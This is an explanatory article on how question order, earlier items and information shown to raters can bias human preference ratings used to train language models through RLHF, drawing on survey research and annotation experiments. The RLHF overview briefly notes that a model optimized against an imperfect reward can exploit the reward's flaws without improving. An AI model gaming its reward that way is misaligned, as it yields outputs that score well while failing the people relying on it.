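# How question order and source information bias human ratings of AI outputs

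## How human ratings become a training signal

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting the next word across a vast body of writing. That alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further, partly on human judgments. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and this is repeated thousands of times. Survey researchers have long known that people's answers to a question can depend on the questions and information that came just before it. If this also holds for people judging AI outputs, some of what a model learns as human preference may result from the order of the questions and the information shown with them.

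Human ratings become a training signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides into three steps. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions by having it imitate well-written answers. They then collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more outputs a person judged better, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its outputs earn high scores from the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this procedure in 2022.

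RLHF is now used alongside other methods, notably reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI systems also do some of the judging. Human judgment is still used where no automatic check exists. For example, Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) that a program cannot easily verify the creativity, pace or plot of a story. The people who judge outputs are called raters or, in many papers, annotators or labelers.

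### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* is a set of 40,476 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, whose researchers also published the instructions given to raters. One example in the instructions uses the prompt "Who won the Euro 2024", about the European football championship. The first answer is that Spain won on 13 July in Munich, and the second is that England won on 14 July in Berlin. Spain actually won on 14 July in Berlin. Raters should prefer the first answer, even though it has two errors and the second has only one, because it correctly names the winner, which is what the user asked for.

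The real prompts in the dataset come from logs of people's conversations with chatbots, and two different models from a pool of 17 write the answers. The rater first decides whether to skip the item, for example if it contains personal data or asks for medical advice. The rater then scores each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. The rater also ticks boxes such as "Key information is missing" and justifies each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. Finally, the rater compares the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explains the choice in a sentence or two.

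Three to five raters score each pair of answers independently. If four raters give −3, −2, −2 and +1, the researchers keep the three closest scores (−3, −2 and −2) and round their average to −2, so the first answer wins. They discard an item if its three closest scores differ by more than two points or if any rater found neither answer valid.

What the reward model needs from this is small: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The reward model is itself usually a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. The usual link between rewards and raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

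P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The predicted probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))), where rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers and exp is the exponential function. Suppose A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.8. The gap is 0.4 and exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, so the probability is 1/1.67, or about 0.60. This means about 60 raters in 100 are predicted to choose A. The figure is 50 with no gap and 88 with a gap of 2.

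The formula assumes that each answer has a hidden positive strength and that A wins with a probability equal to its share of the combined strength, pA/(pA + pB). Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) gives the line above. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.8 would produce the same 60%. Comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book.

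Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate unknown rewards from known choices. The computer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the model scores A 0.4 higher than B, the penalty is 0.51 when the raters chose A and 0.91 when they chose B, so a surprising choice changes the model more. This method assumes that each answer has one fixed quality and that raters' choices are noisy measurements of it. The plain formula has no term for what a rater read or answered beforehand, although a statistician can add one.

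In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves far from its starting version because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a model optimized for an imperfect reward can exploit the reward's flaws without getting any better. Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference records.

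A standard reward model takes in a prompt and an answer, but not the boxes, scores or instructions that came before the rater's choice in the questionnaire. If any of those influenced the choice, training still treats it like every other choice. This follows from the format of the data, but experiments are needed to measure how often choices change and by how much.

### Choices, scores and questionnaires

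The simplest rating format is a forced choice. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared pairs of long research reports and chose either "Prefer Report 1" or "Prefer Report 2". They could not declare a tie because pilot studies had shown that allowing ties made borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data. Other projects have raters indicate how strong their preference is. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. Anthropic used the eight-point scale in early work on its Claude models, but reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

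Raters can score one answer at a time, such as on a scale from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down beneath a chatbot's reply. Developers can turn these ratings into preference data by pairing the best-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Because nobody compared the two answers directly, the result depends on raters applying the same standard to each answer.

NVIDIA's form combines both formats. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a similar process for a search assistant on the platform RedNote, in which raters score each answer on factual grounding, safety and format before they compare a pair. On NVIDIA's form, the scores are supposed to guide the comparison. A difference of up to one point in helpfulness corresponds to "slightly better", one to two points to "better", and two or more to "much better". A rater who has just given both answers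 a 4 has therefore partly decided the comparison before reaching it. This makes the data more consistent, but because the instructions tell every rater to score first, the dataset cannot show what the same people would have chosen had the comparison come first.

### What reaches a rater before the verdict

Besides earlier questions about the same item, a rater may have seen instructions, training examples, earlier items, labels naming an answer's source, and descriptions of what the model can do. Recent documentation contains examples of most of these.

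Rating instructions vary in how specific they are. The raters who compared research reports had a fixed order of priorities for hard cases, with relevance to the request first and coherence last, and were told not to favour a report for its length or number of citations. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many projects instead tend to leave the criteria open, especially when the raters are experts, so that the reward model can learn them from the raters' choices. Raters without fixed criteria have to find their own, and whatever came up a minute earlier comes easily to mind.

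Raters then practice before they start judging. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), they completed a tutorial with two worked examples and two practice items before judging ten pairs. The research-report project was stricter and admitted only raters who agreed with the researchers' predetermined answers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. Its raters then judged up to 30 pairs a day, so they made most of their judgments after a run of others.

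That project also removed model names from the screen, a form of blinding. NVIDIA's guidelines describe a task in which raters do not see model names but learn at the outset that both answers come from AI models. Raters also read a list of things those models may be unable to do, such as opening a web page or knowing today's date. On RedNote, raters see the model's analysis of what the user wanted, alongside retrieved reference notes. The stated purpose is to ground their judgments in accurate information.

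The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles both images and text, describes using existing reward models to rank the answers first, "offering initial guidance for human annotators". This is meant to make rating more efficient. But if raters rely on that guidance, the new labels will repeat some of the old reward models' preferences, and the next reward model will be trained on them as if they were human preferences.

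### Context effects, noise and position bias

A context effect is a change in how people answer the same question, caused by what came before it. If the order of the questions causes the change, it is called a question order effect. For example, a rater who has just ticked "Contains incorrect information" might give accuracy more weight when comparing responses than a rater who starts with the comparison. Context effects can move a judgment towards the earlier information (assimilation) or away from it (contrast).

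Unlike systematic bias, random errors from misreading, fatigue or misclicks tend to cancel out when there are enough raters. Suppose 60% of raters would prefer answer A if they saw no earlier question. The more raters a project hires, the closer its result should come to 60%. But if an earlier question raises the share to 70%, the result will move closer to 70% instead. Spending more on raters then makes the estimate more precise without removing the 10-point bias.

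High agreement between raters does not rule out context effects. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and they attribute this partly to filtering out outliers and heavily disputed items. Agreement on the research reports was lower: two raters chose the same report 71.4% of the time. But raters on one project work from the same instructions, and an influence they all share can raise agreement as easily as lower it.

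Raters also differ from one another in lasting ways. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people within each country varied widely in the values they favoured in chatbot answers, for instance religious and traditional values versus secular ones. People presumably bring such preferences from one questionnaire to the next. A context effect, by contrast, occurs when comparable people answer differently after a different lead-in.

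In existing data, context effects are hard to tell apart from other causes, as in NVIDIA's dataset. Raters hired through the company Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, with scores peaking near −2 and +2. Raters from another company, Translated, judged the multilingual items, and their final scores peaked near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more strongly, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Only the first of these would be a context effect. A difference between the two groups of raters could also explain the pattern. Finding out which explanation is right would require randomly assigning raters to different versions of the procedure, which survey researchers call a split-ballot experiment.

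Finally, the layout of a comparison can cause position bias, a tendency to favour the answer on one side of the screen or the one that comes first. Projects deal with it by shuffling the sides. In NVIDIA's data, the average verdict was −0.003 on the scale from −3 to +3, which suggests little overall lean to either side. Shuffling does not remove the effect of an earlier question about accuracy, because that question would help the more accurate answer on either side.

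### How much of the procedure becomes public

Collecting preference data is largely a commercial business. The buyer and a data vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. Lambert says that delivery typically takes six weeks, with the first weeks used for calibration, and that a smaller contract costs about $500,000. NVIDIA's two vendors supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and that the effect of small changes in the rating interface is not well studied.

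Developers also disclose less in general than they did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave them an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The drop is only a rough sign, because the index covers far more than preference data, and both its indicators and the companies it scored changed between editions.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34.1% and reported on training for 18.7%. Studies in which people evaluated model outputs disclosed less than studies that built datasets. An AI model extracted these figures, and it agreed with a human-made standard about as well as two human readers agreed with each other. The authors think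 their keyword search may have made disclosure look more common than it is across the field. A project that released no guidelines may still have had them, and published guidelines may not show the screen that raters saw or the order of the questions on it.

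## How earlier questions change later answers

In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist news reporters to report back to their home countries, and 37% said yes. Among respondents who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes to admitting the Communist reporters. In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) attribute the difference to a norm of evenhandedness, which makes it hard for people who have just claimed a right for their own side to refuse it to the other side.

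A 36-point gap is unusually large. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller one. Still, order effects appear often enough that psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how they arise.

### Four steps to an answer

Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski divide answering a survey question into four steps. Respondents understand the question, search their memory for relevant information, combine what they find into a judgment, and fit that judgment to one of the answer options. They can also return to an earlier step, for instance when an answer option makes them rethink what the question means, and many do not carry out every step carefully. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) applies this model to people who label data for AI.

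An earlier question can interfere at any of these steps, and it is often hard to say which. In 1979, Schuman and Presser found that 61% of Americans thought a married woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she did not want any more children. Only 48% thought so when the question came after one about abortion when there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. The earlier question may have changed how respondents understood the later one. People assume that nobody asks the same thing twice, so they may have taken the second question to be about women with some reason other than a birth defect. The change may instead have come at the judgment step, because not wanting more children seems a weaker reason next to a birth defect. Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, and nobody mentioned birth defects, which counts against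 the first explanation.

The simplest effect is on recall. Someone who has just answered a question about their marriage is likely to think of it when asked about their life as a whole. An earlier question can also change the answer a person reports without changing their view of the subject. Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, give the example of a person who rates the weather in the Midwest after rating the weather in Hawaii. The person would give the Midwest a 3, but suspects that Hawaii has made it look worse than it is and writes down a 5.

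Eckman and colleagues explain that opinions are especially vulnerable to question order because people often have no settled opinion and form one when asked. A rater who has just read an AI model's answer for the first time has no settled opinion of it either.

### Assimilation or contrast

The four steps don't explain which way an answer will move. Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless address this with their inclusion/exclusion model, which assumes that every evaluation compares a mental picture of the thing being judged (the target) with a mental picture of a standard. People form both pictures on the spot from whatever comes to mind most easily, and stop searching once they have enough to feel reasonably sure.

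When people include information in their impression of the target, it produces assimilation, so a bad feature makes the target look worse. When they include it in the standard they compare the target with, it produces contrast, so a terrible example makes almost any target look better. People can also leave information out of their impression of the target without using it as a standard. Leaving out a good feature makes that target look worse but doesn't affect other targets.

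*Mental Construal Processes* (Schwarz and Bless, 2007) describes an experiment in which German participants thought about a politician who had been involved in a scandal. This lowered their trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in each specific politician they rated. The model explains both results. The scandal-ridden politician belongs to the group, so people include him in their picture of it, but he can only serve as a standard of comparison when they judge another individual.

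People include information in their impression of the target only if it passes three tests, which they usually apply without noticing. They consider why the information came to mind, whether it describes the target, and whether using it would be appropriate in the conversation. Information that fails any of these tests may instead become part of the standard they compare the target with.

People usually assume that whatever comes to mind is their own reaction to what they are judging, so it passes the first test. If they suspect that an outside influence brought it to mind, they exclude it and often overcorrect. Strack and colleagues had participants learn words in what looked like a separate study before they formed an impression of a person. The impressions shifted towards the words when nobody mentioned them again, and away from the words when the researchers reminded participants of them.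 According to Bless and Schwarz, an earlier survey question is different. People remember it, but they treat it as part of the same conversation, and they produced the information themselves by answering. Knowing that the question came first therefore does not reliably lead to contrast.

A single question can influence whether people treat information as describing the thing they are rating. Bless and Schwarz asked some Germans which party their widely respected president, Richard von Weizsäcker, had belonged to for more than 20 years. They asked others which office set him apart from party politics. The first group then rated his party more favourably, although both groups had been thinking about the same man. In another experiment, participants rated a bottle of wine more highly after a question that grouped it with lobster than after one that grouped it with cigarettes.

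The conversational test comes from everyday talk, where people avoid repeating what they have already told someone. Schwarz, Strack and Mai studied it in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences* (1990) by asking people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life. The correlation between the two answers (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first. Asking about marriage first led happily married people to report more satisfaction with life and unhappily married people to report less.

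If the two questions seem to belong together, however, respondents may take the second to mean "apart from your marriage, which you have already told us about", and their answers can then move the other way. Asking several specific questions first removes this ambiguity, because the general question then sounds like a request to sum up. When questions on work, leisure and marriage came first, the correlation between marital and life satisfaction was 0.43, higher than with no earlier question but lower than when only the marriage question came first.

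That last figure also illustrates the model's predictions about the size of the effect. Extreme information should have more effect than mild information, and any one piece should matter less when a person has many others in mind. An election study by Simmons, Bickart and Lynch found that earlier questions influenced later political answers less as the vote approached, presumably because voters had more information in mind by then.

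This explanation is weaker at predicting results in advance. Bless and Schwarz acknowledge that experiments like the one on von Weizsäcker show what happens once people have categorized information in a certain way, but show little about what would lead them to categorize it that way unprompted. This matters in opinion polls. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Clinton was rated honest and trustworthy by 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore fell from 68% to 60%. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when each man came first, but 3 points when each came second.

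David Moore, who analysed these polls in 2002, called this a consistency effect and thought that people saw the two men as similar. But when Gallup asked the same question about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole in 1995, the gap between them widened. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives figures that leave out people without an opinion. Gingrich fell from 48% when he was asked about first to 41% when he was asked about second, while Dole rose from 69% to 71%. Gingrich and Dole were both leading Republicans, just as Clinton and Gore were both leading Democrats, so although each result is easy to explain afterwards, it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted both from the wording.

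Moore also found that Americans were more likely to say that many white people dislike black people when they had first been asked whether many black people dislike white people, and vice versa. Support for admitting the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson to the Hall of Fame was lower for whichever player was asked about second.

### How well the effects hold up

The most thorough replication is by Stark and colleagues, who repeated two classic experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries between 2013 and 2015. In one, respondents answer separate questions about whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money to influence elections. In the original American experiment of 1947, 13% supported allowing businesses to do this when that question came first, and 24% did when it followed the union question. Support for allowing unions to do it was 23% when the union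 question came first and 16% when it came second.

If evenhandedness is the cause, order should matter only where people already favour one side. People did so in seven of the 11 samples, and the predicted effect appeared in all of these except Iceland. In the four samples where people saw no difference between unions and businesses, order had no detectable effect. This is good evidence for the explanation, which predicts no effect in those samples. In the United States, order shifted answers by 5 to 6 points in 2014, less than in 1947.

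The abortion experiment produced a stranger result. Asking about the birth defect first lowered support for the married woman in 13 of 14 samples, by between 3 points (Sweden) and 21 points (Germany), though the drop in one of the two American samples could have been chance. Japan showed no effect. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, the two reasons for abortion received equal support when each was asked about first. Neither explanation of the effect should apply in those countries, but it appeared there too, so the cause of this well-established effect remains unclear.

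Stark and colleagues also tested whether question order affects more educated people less. Education made no consistent difference in either experiment, although the effect may have been slightly weaker among the more educated in the pooled abortion data. A project that hires highly educated raters should not assume that question order won't affect their answers.

Question order has also had large effects in more recent surveys. In 2014, 86% of respondents agreed that it is sometimes acceptable for a parent to spank a child, but only 70% agreed after a question about a man hitting a woman, according to an analysis by the political psychologist David Wilson reported in The Journalist's Resource. Mackey, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Science on the mind*, found that people who answered questions about science before questions about religion or the paranormal expressed more trust in scientists.

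The effect of question order can also depend on whether the questions share a screen. For *How does question order impact survey responses?* (Jones, 2024), the polling company YouGov had 2,000 American adults rate both main political parties from −3 to +3. When each party had its own screen, people rated their own party about half a point lower if they had rated the opposing party first. When both parties appeared on one screen, order had no significant effect. Strong partisans shifted less than people who only leaned towards a party, although Jones had not planned that analysis in advance.

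Some changes in question order have very little effect. *Where to place sensitive questions?* tested whether to put eight questions about racial attitudes before or after a passage about the Black Lives Matter movement. Among 885 white Americans, the order changed measured racial attitudes by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and support for the movement by about 0.03, and neither difference was statistically significant. The questions were clearly relevant to the topic, so relevance alone is not enough to produce a noticeable effect.

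The satisfaction experiment has not replicated as well. *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records a failed attempt in Many Labs 2, a large international project from 2018. The project measured the effect as q, the difference between two correlations after a standard transformation. The original correlations of 0.67 and 0.32 give a q of 0.48. The replication gave −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to −0.02, so asking the specific question first slightly weakened the link. The new respondents may have seen the two questions as belonging together and avoided repeating themselves, which would fit the model. But because the model can explain either result, neither one supports it much. An earlier meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi found only a small and inconsistent effect of previous questions on life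 satisfaction, as Schimmack reports on the blog Replication Index.

### The dispute over priming

Several well-known results on priming, the claim that incidental exposure to words or images changes what people later think or do, have failed to replicate, and readers may suspect that question order effects are similarly unreliable. The *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018) retested a 1979 study in which hostility-related material made people judge an ambiguous character as more hostile. It found no effect that is "practically and routinely detectable" with current methods. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* tested 13 effects on 6,344 participants. Ten replicated consistently, but showing people a flag did not make them more conservative, and showing them money did not make them more supportive of the existing social system.

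In an earlier study, people thought a manager was more powerful when a longer vertical line separated the manager from the team on an organization chart. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the study with 7,890 participants, and the effect fell from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.03. In the same project, however, people were still more willing to travel for a discount on a cheap item (49%) than for the same discount on an expensive one (32%).

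These failures weaken part of the inclusion/exclusion model. Bless and Schwarz's evidence on why information comes to mind comes mainly from the kind of priming studies that later proved unreliable, so the claim that awareness turns assimilation into contrast deserves less confidence. The survey experiments do not depend on a flag or a line on a chart influencing a distant judgment unnoticed, because respondents answer one question and then, moments later, another on a related subject. The two main experiments have also held up in large random samples of the population, and the failure of flag priming does not change that. By the same reasoning, their success does not make the satisfaction experiment more reliable.

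### A regularity in the numbers

Most theories of order effects predict at most the direction of the effect. Wang and Busemeyer derived a more exact prediction, which they call the QQ equality, for "quantum question". It states that reversing the order of two yes-or-no questions does not change the share of people who answer yes to one and no to the other. Their figures for Clinton and Gore, which again exclude people who had no opinion, fit it closely. Each cell gives the percentage with Clinton first, then with Gore first.

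| | Gore honest: yes | Gore honest: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinton honest: yes** | 49.0 / 56.3 | 4.5 / 2.6 |
| **Clinton honest: no** | 17.7 / 19.9 | 28.9 / 21.3 |

Changing the question order moved many people from answering "no" about both men to answering "yes" about both. But the share who trusted exactly one of them was nearly the same, at 22.1% with Clinton first and 22.5% with Gore first.

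The prediction comes from the mathematics of quantum theory, used only as a theory of probability. The model represents a person's belief as a vector of length 1 and each possible answer as a direction, or a set of directions, in the same space. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the vector's projection onto it. After the person answers, the vector turns to point along that projection, so the person answers the next question from a changed belief.

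Write A and B for the operations that cast the shadow on "yes" to each question, and 1 − A and 1 − B for "no". With A first, the probability of two matching answers is the expected value, for the starting belief, of

ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A).

Applying the same projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, so AA = A, and the expression simplifies to 1 − A − B + AB + BA. Swapping A and B doesn't change this result, so the share of matching answers is the same in both orders, and so is the share of differing answers. Ordinary probability models can also reproduce order effects, but they do not generally require this equality.

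Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) found strong support for this prediction in 70 national surveys. *Does the coexistence of literal and figurative meanings in metaphor comprehension yield novel meaning?* also tested it by asking people about metaphorical sentences, and the 949 valid responses appear to follow the predicted pattern.

The equality should hold only if nothing changes except the order. It failed for the baseball players, about whom 34% of respondents gave differing answers in one order and 19% in the other. Gallup had told respondents about each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him, so they got new information between the two questions. Inside Science reports that the equality also failed in a survey with a third question in between, as Wang's team had predicted.

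The quantum explanation is less certain. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that the standard version cannot account for both order effects and people's tendency to repeat an answer when asked again. Busemeyer and Wang (2017) replied in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* with an experiment on 325 people. They report that an intervening question made people less likely to repeat their answer, as their theory predicts. The regularity is useful whichever side is right, but it does not predict how large an order effect will be, and it also holds for two questions that do not influence each other.

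### What the theory predicts for someone judging a text

Almost all of this evidence concerns opinions about politics, people and personal life, so applying it to ratings of AI outputs is an inference. The satisfaction experiment suggests that if raters judge a text's accuracy before its overall quality, accuracy will weigh more heavily in the overall rating. This would raise the scores of accurate texts and lower those of inaccurate ones, so the average score might not change. In a comparison of two texts, the more accurate one would win more often. But if the form presents the two questions as a pair, some raters may read "overall" as "apart from accuracy" and give accuracy less weight than they otherwise would. When a form asks for scores on several qualities before the comparison, as NVIDIA's does, raters should be more likely to treat the comparison as a request to sum up, so each quality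 should influence the verdict without any one dominating.

An awful text earlier in the session should make the next text look better by comparison. If the form instead asks how good the model's writing is in general, the awful text should lower the rating because it counts as an example of that writing. In preference data, an earlier awful text should make both texts in a pair look better, so a rater's choice between them should hardly change, even if scores given one at a time rise. The abortion data show a rough parallel at the level of countries. Question order changed support for the married woman by as much as 21 points, but the countries' relative positions stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two orders.

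A rater who has accepted a joke about one political party may feel obliged to be evenhanded and accept a similar joke about the other. This should change the answers only of raters who would otherwise have treated the two jokes differently.

The theory predicts little or no effect in some cases. An earlier question about spelling should not change the rating of a text if the rater would have noticed the spelling anyway. An earlier question should also make little or no difference if it is irrelevant to the text, or if the text has so many obvious faults that a reminder of one more would not change the rating.

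In other cases, an earlier question could raise or lower a later rating. Suppose a rater has to check a long answer for factual errors before rating it overall, and finds one wrong date. If the error seems typical of the answer, it will lower the overall rating. But the rater may instead dismiss it as a slip and, having set it aside, judge the rest more kindly. The inclusion/exclusion model allows for both effects, and which one occurs probably depends on the rater, the error and the wording of the form.

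## Question order in labelling and rating tasks

Researchers can check these predictions by giving comparable raters the same texts with the questions arranged differently. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) did this in *Annotation Sensitivity*, using tweets rather than chatbot answers. They paid 917 Americans on the research platform Prolific to say whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the form. They then trained classifiers on the labels. They use "annotation sensitivity" to mean the effects of data-collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them.

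### Five versions of one form

Kern and colleagues took 3,000 tweets from a collection that other raters had already labelled. They deliberately included many borderline cases, so the earlier raters had disagreed about nearly two-thirds of the tweets. The effects in the experiment are therefore probably larger than they would be with a random sample of tweets.

All the raters read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or demeans its members, and offensive language as highly offensive language that falls short of hate speech. A tweet could contain both. Each rater labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet got labels from three raters in each version, which produced 44,900 usable ratings. The table gives the share of ratings in which raters marked each problem.

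| Version | What raters saw | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels and "neither" on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

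Only the comparison of B with C isolates question order, because those two versions use the same screens in a different sequence. Raters marked hate speech 1.4 percentage points more often when that question came first, while the rate for offensive language hardly changed. Kern and colleagues report the hate-speech difference as clearly significant, with a t statistic of 5.93 (values above about 2 usually count as significant). That figure seems too high for the number of ratings. With about 9,000 ratings in each version, a gap of 1.4 points gives a t of about 2 even if every rating is independent, and ratings by the same person are not. Using the same tweets in both versions could raise the t somewhat, but the pure order effect in this experiment looks small and rather uncertain.

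Putting both labels on one screen made a larger difference. Raters marked offensive language about 7 points less often in version A than in B or C. Some may have ticked one box and moved on, a shortcut that survey researchers call satisficing. Seeing the labels side by side may also have led raters to focus on how they differed and choose only one. Button order is a third possible cause, since hate speech always came first. Kern and colleagues say they should have included a sixth version with the buttons reversed. The higher rates on separate screens are not necessarily more accurate. Eckman and colleagues point out that yes-or-no questions make people consider each option, but can also encourage them to say yes regardless of the question.

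In versions D and E, raters went through all their tweets for one label and then started again for the other. They applied each label less often when it came second. Hate speech fell from 33.5% to 31.8%, and offensive language from 59.0% to 54.4%. Question order could explain this, but so could boredom after the first 50 tweets. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but had not tested for it. Across the five versions, the rate for each label varied by about 7 points, but the only comparison that isolates order shows a difference of 1.4 points, and only for hate speech.

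Individual tweets changed labels more often than these averages suggest. Kern and colleagues took the most common label for each tweet in each version and compared the versions using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement interpreted like kappa. Alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. However, different people labelled the tweets in each version, and with only three labels per tweet, one different label can change the majority. Two groups using the same form would therefore also have disagreed somewhat. The study did not repeat any version with new raters, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the form.

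### What the classifiers learned

Kern and colleagues used these ratings to train BERT, a small language model that researchers often use to sort text. They trained on 2,250 of the tweets and kept 750 for testing. They trained one hate-speech classifier and one offensive-language classifier on the ratings from each version of the form. They trained each classifier ten times from different random starting points and tested it on the ratings from all five versions.

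Classifiers trained and tested on ratings from the same version did no better than those trained on one version and tested on another. They should have done better if the ratings from each version had reflected a distinct idea of hate speech. The systematic differences between versions may have been too small or too irregular for BERT to learn. The test may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference of a few points.

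The training version still made some difference to balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's success rates on tweets with the label and tweets without it. On test ratings pooled from all versions, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.772 (A) to 0.802 (C) for offensive language and from 0.681 (C) to 0.704 (B) for hate speech.

The hate-speech result involves versions B and C, which differ only in question order. The two classifiers had almost the same ROC-AUC (0.803 for B and 0.800 for C), which measures how well a classifier ranks tweets, regardless of the threshold for labelling them hate speech. A gap in balanced accuracy with almost none in ROC-AUC is what we would expect if question order changed how readily the classifier labelled tweets as hate speech but not how it ranked them. The gap in balanced accuracy is small, though, and would need replicating before it could support strong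 conclusions.

The choice of test ratings often affected classifier scores more than the choice of training ratings did, especially on ROC-AUC. Offensive-language classifiers scored worse against version D's ratings, which raters gave in their second pass, than against version E's, which raters gave in their first. The same model could therefore look better or worse depending on which version produced the test data.

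Classifiers trained on different versions of the form agreed with one another more than the groups of raters did. For hate speech, their alpha was 0.75 to 0.84. Training on thousands of ratings averages out much of the random disagreement between people, but it doesn't remove a shift that the form causes.

### Earlier questions, earlier items and later work

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), found a larger order effect in a hate-speech labelling task. Kern and colleagues report that raters in that study marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate-speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Offensive language did not show the same pattern. Raters marked 33.8% of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second.

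In both studies, raters marked more hate speech when asked about it first, but the same was not true of offensive language. Raters who have just called a tweet offensive may feel they have already expressed their disapproval and see less need to also label it hate speech, though neither study tested this explanation.

Earlier items, like earlier questions, can affect ratings. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, summarizes a 2024 follow-up in which raters became less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive as they got further through the task. The trend was statistically significant but small, and Eckman and colleagues note that the design could not show why it occurred. Raters may have grown tired, or the worst tweets may have made later ones seem mild. Either way, the trend is another reason not to attribute the second-pass drop in versions D and E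 to question order.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017), looked for links between successive answers in three existing datasets. They found that giving a label could make raters more or less likely to give it again, and that in rating tasks a poor item could raise or lower the next item's score. The inclusion/exclusion model allows for both directions. Because the direction can vary, a project cannot apply one standard correction to every dataset.

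In an experiment in Beck's dissertation, people checked suggested labels that the researchers presented as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a suggestion when flagging an error required them to supply the right value. Survey researchers call a similar habit motivated misreporting, in which respondents learn that answering "yes" leads to follow-up questions and start to answer "no". The questions that follow an item can therefore also affect its answer once raters know the form. If a form requires a written explanation for every error, raters have a reason to report fewer errors.

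### The same tweets, labelled by language models

AI systems now do some of the judging, so it matters whether they are less sensitive than people to the design of the form, and whether they could serve as a cheap test of it before people use it. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. They asked for the two labels separately, together in one order, or together in the reverse order. They presented tweets singly or in batches of six, and either did or did not ask how confident the model was. Each model went through all 12 resulting designs three times.

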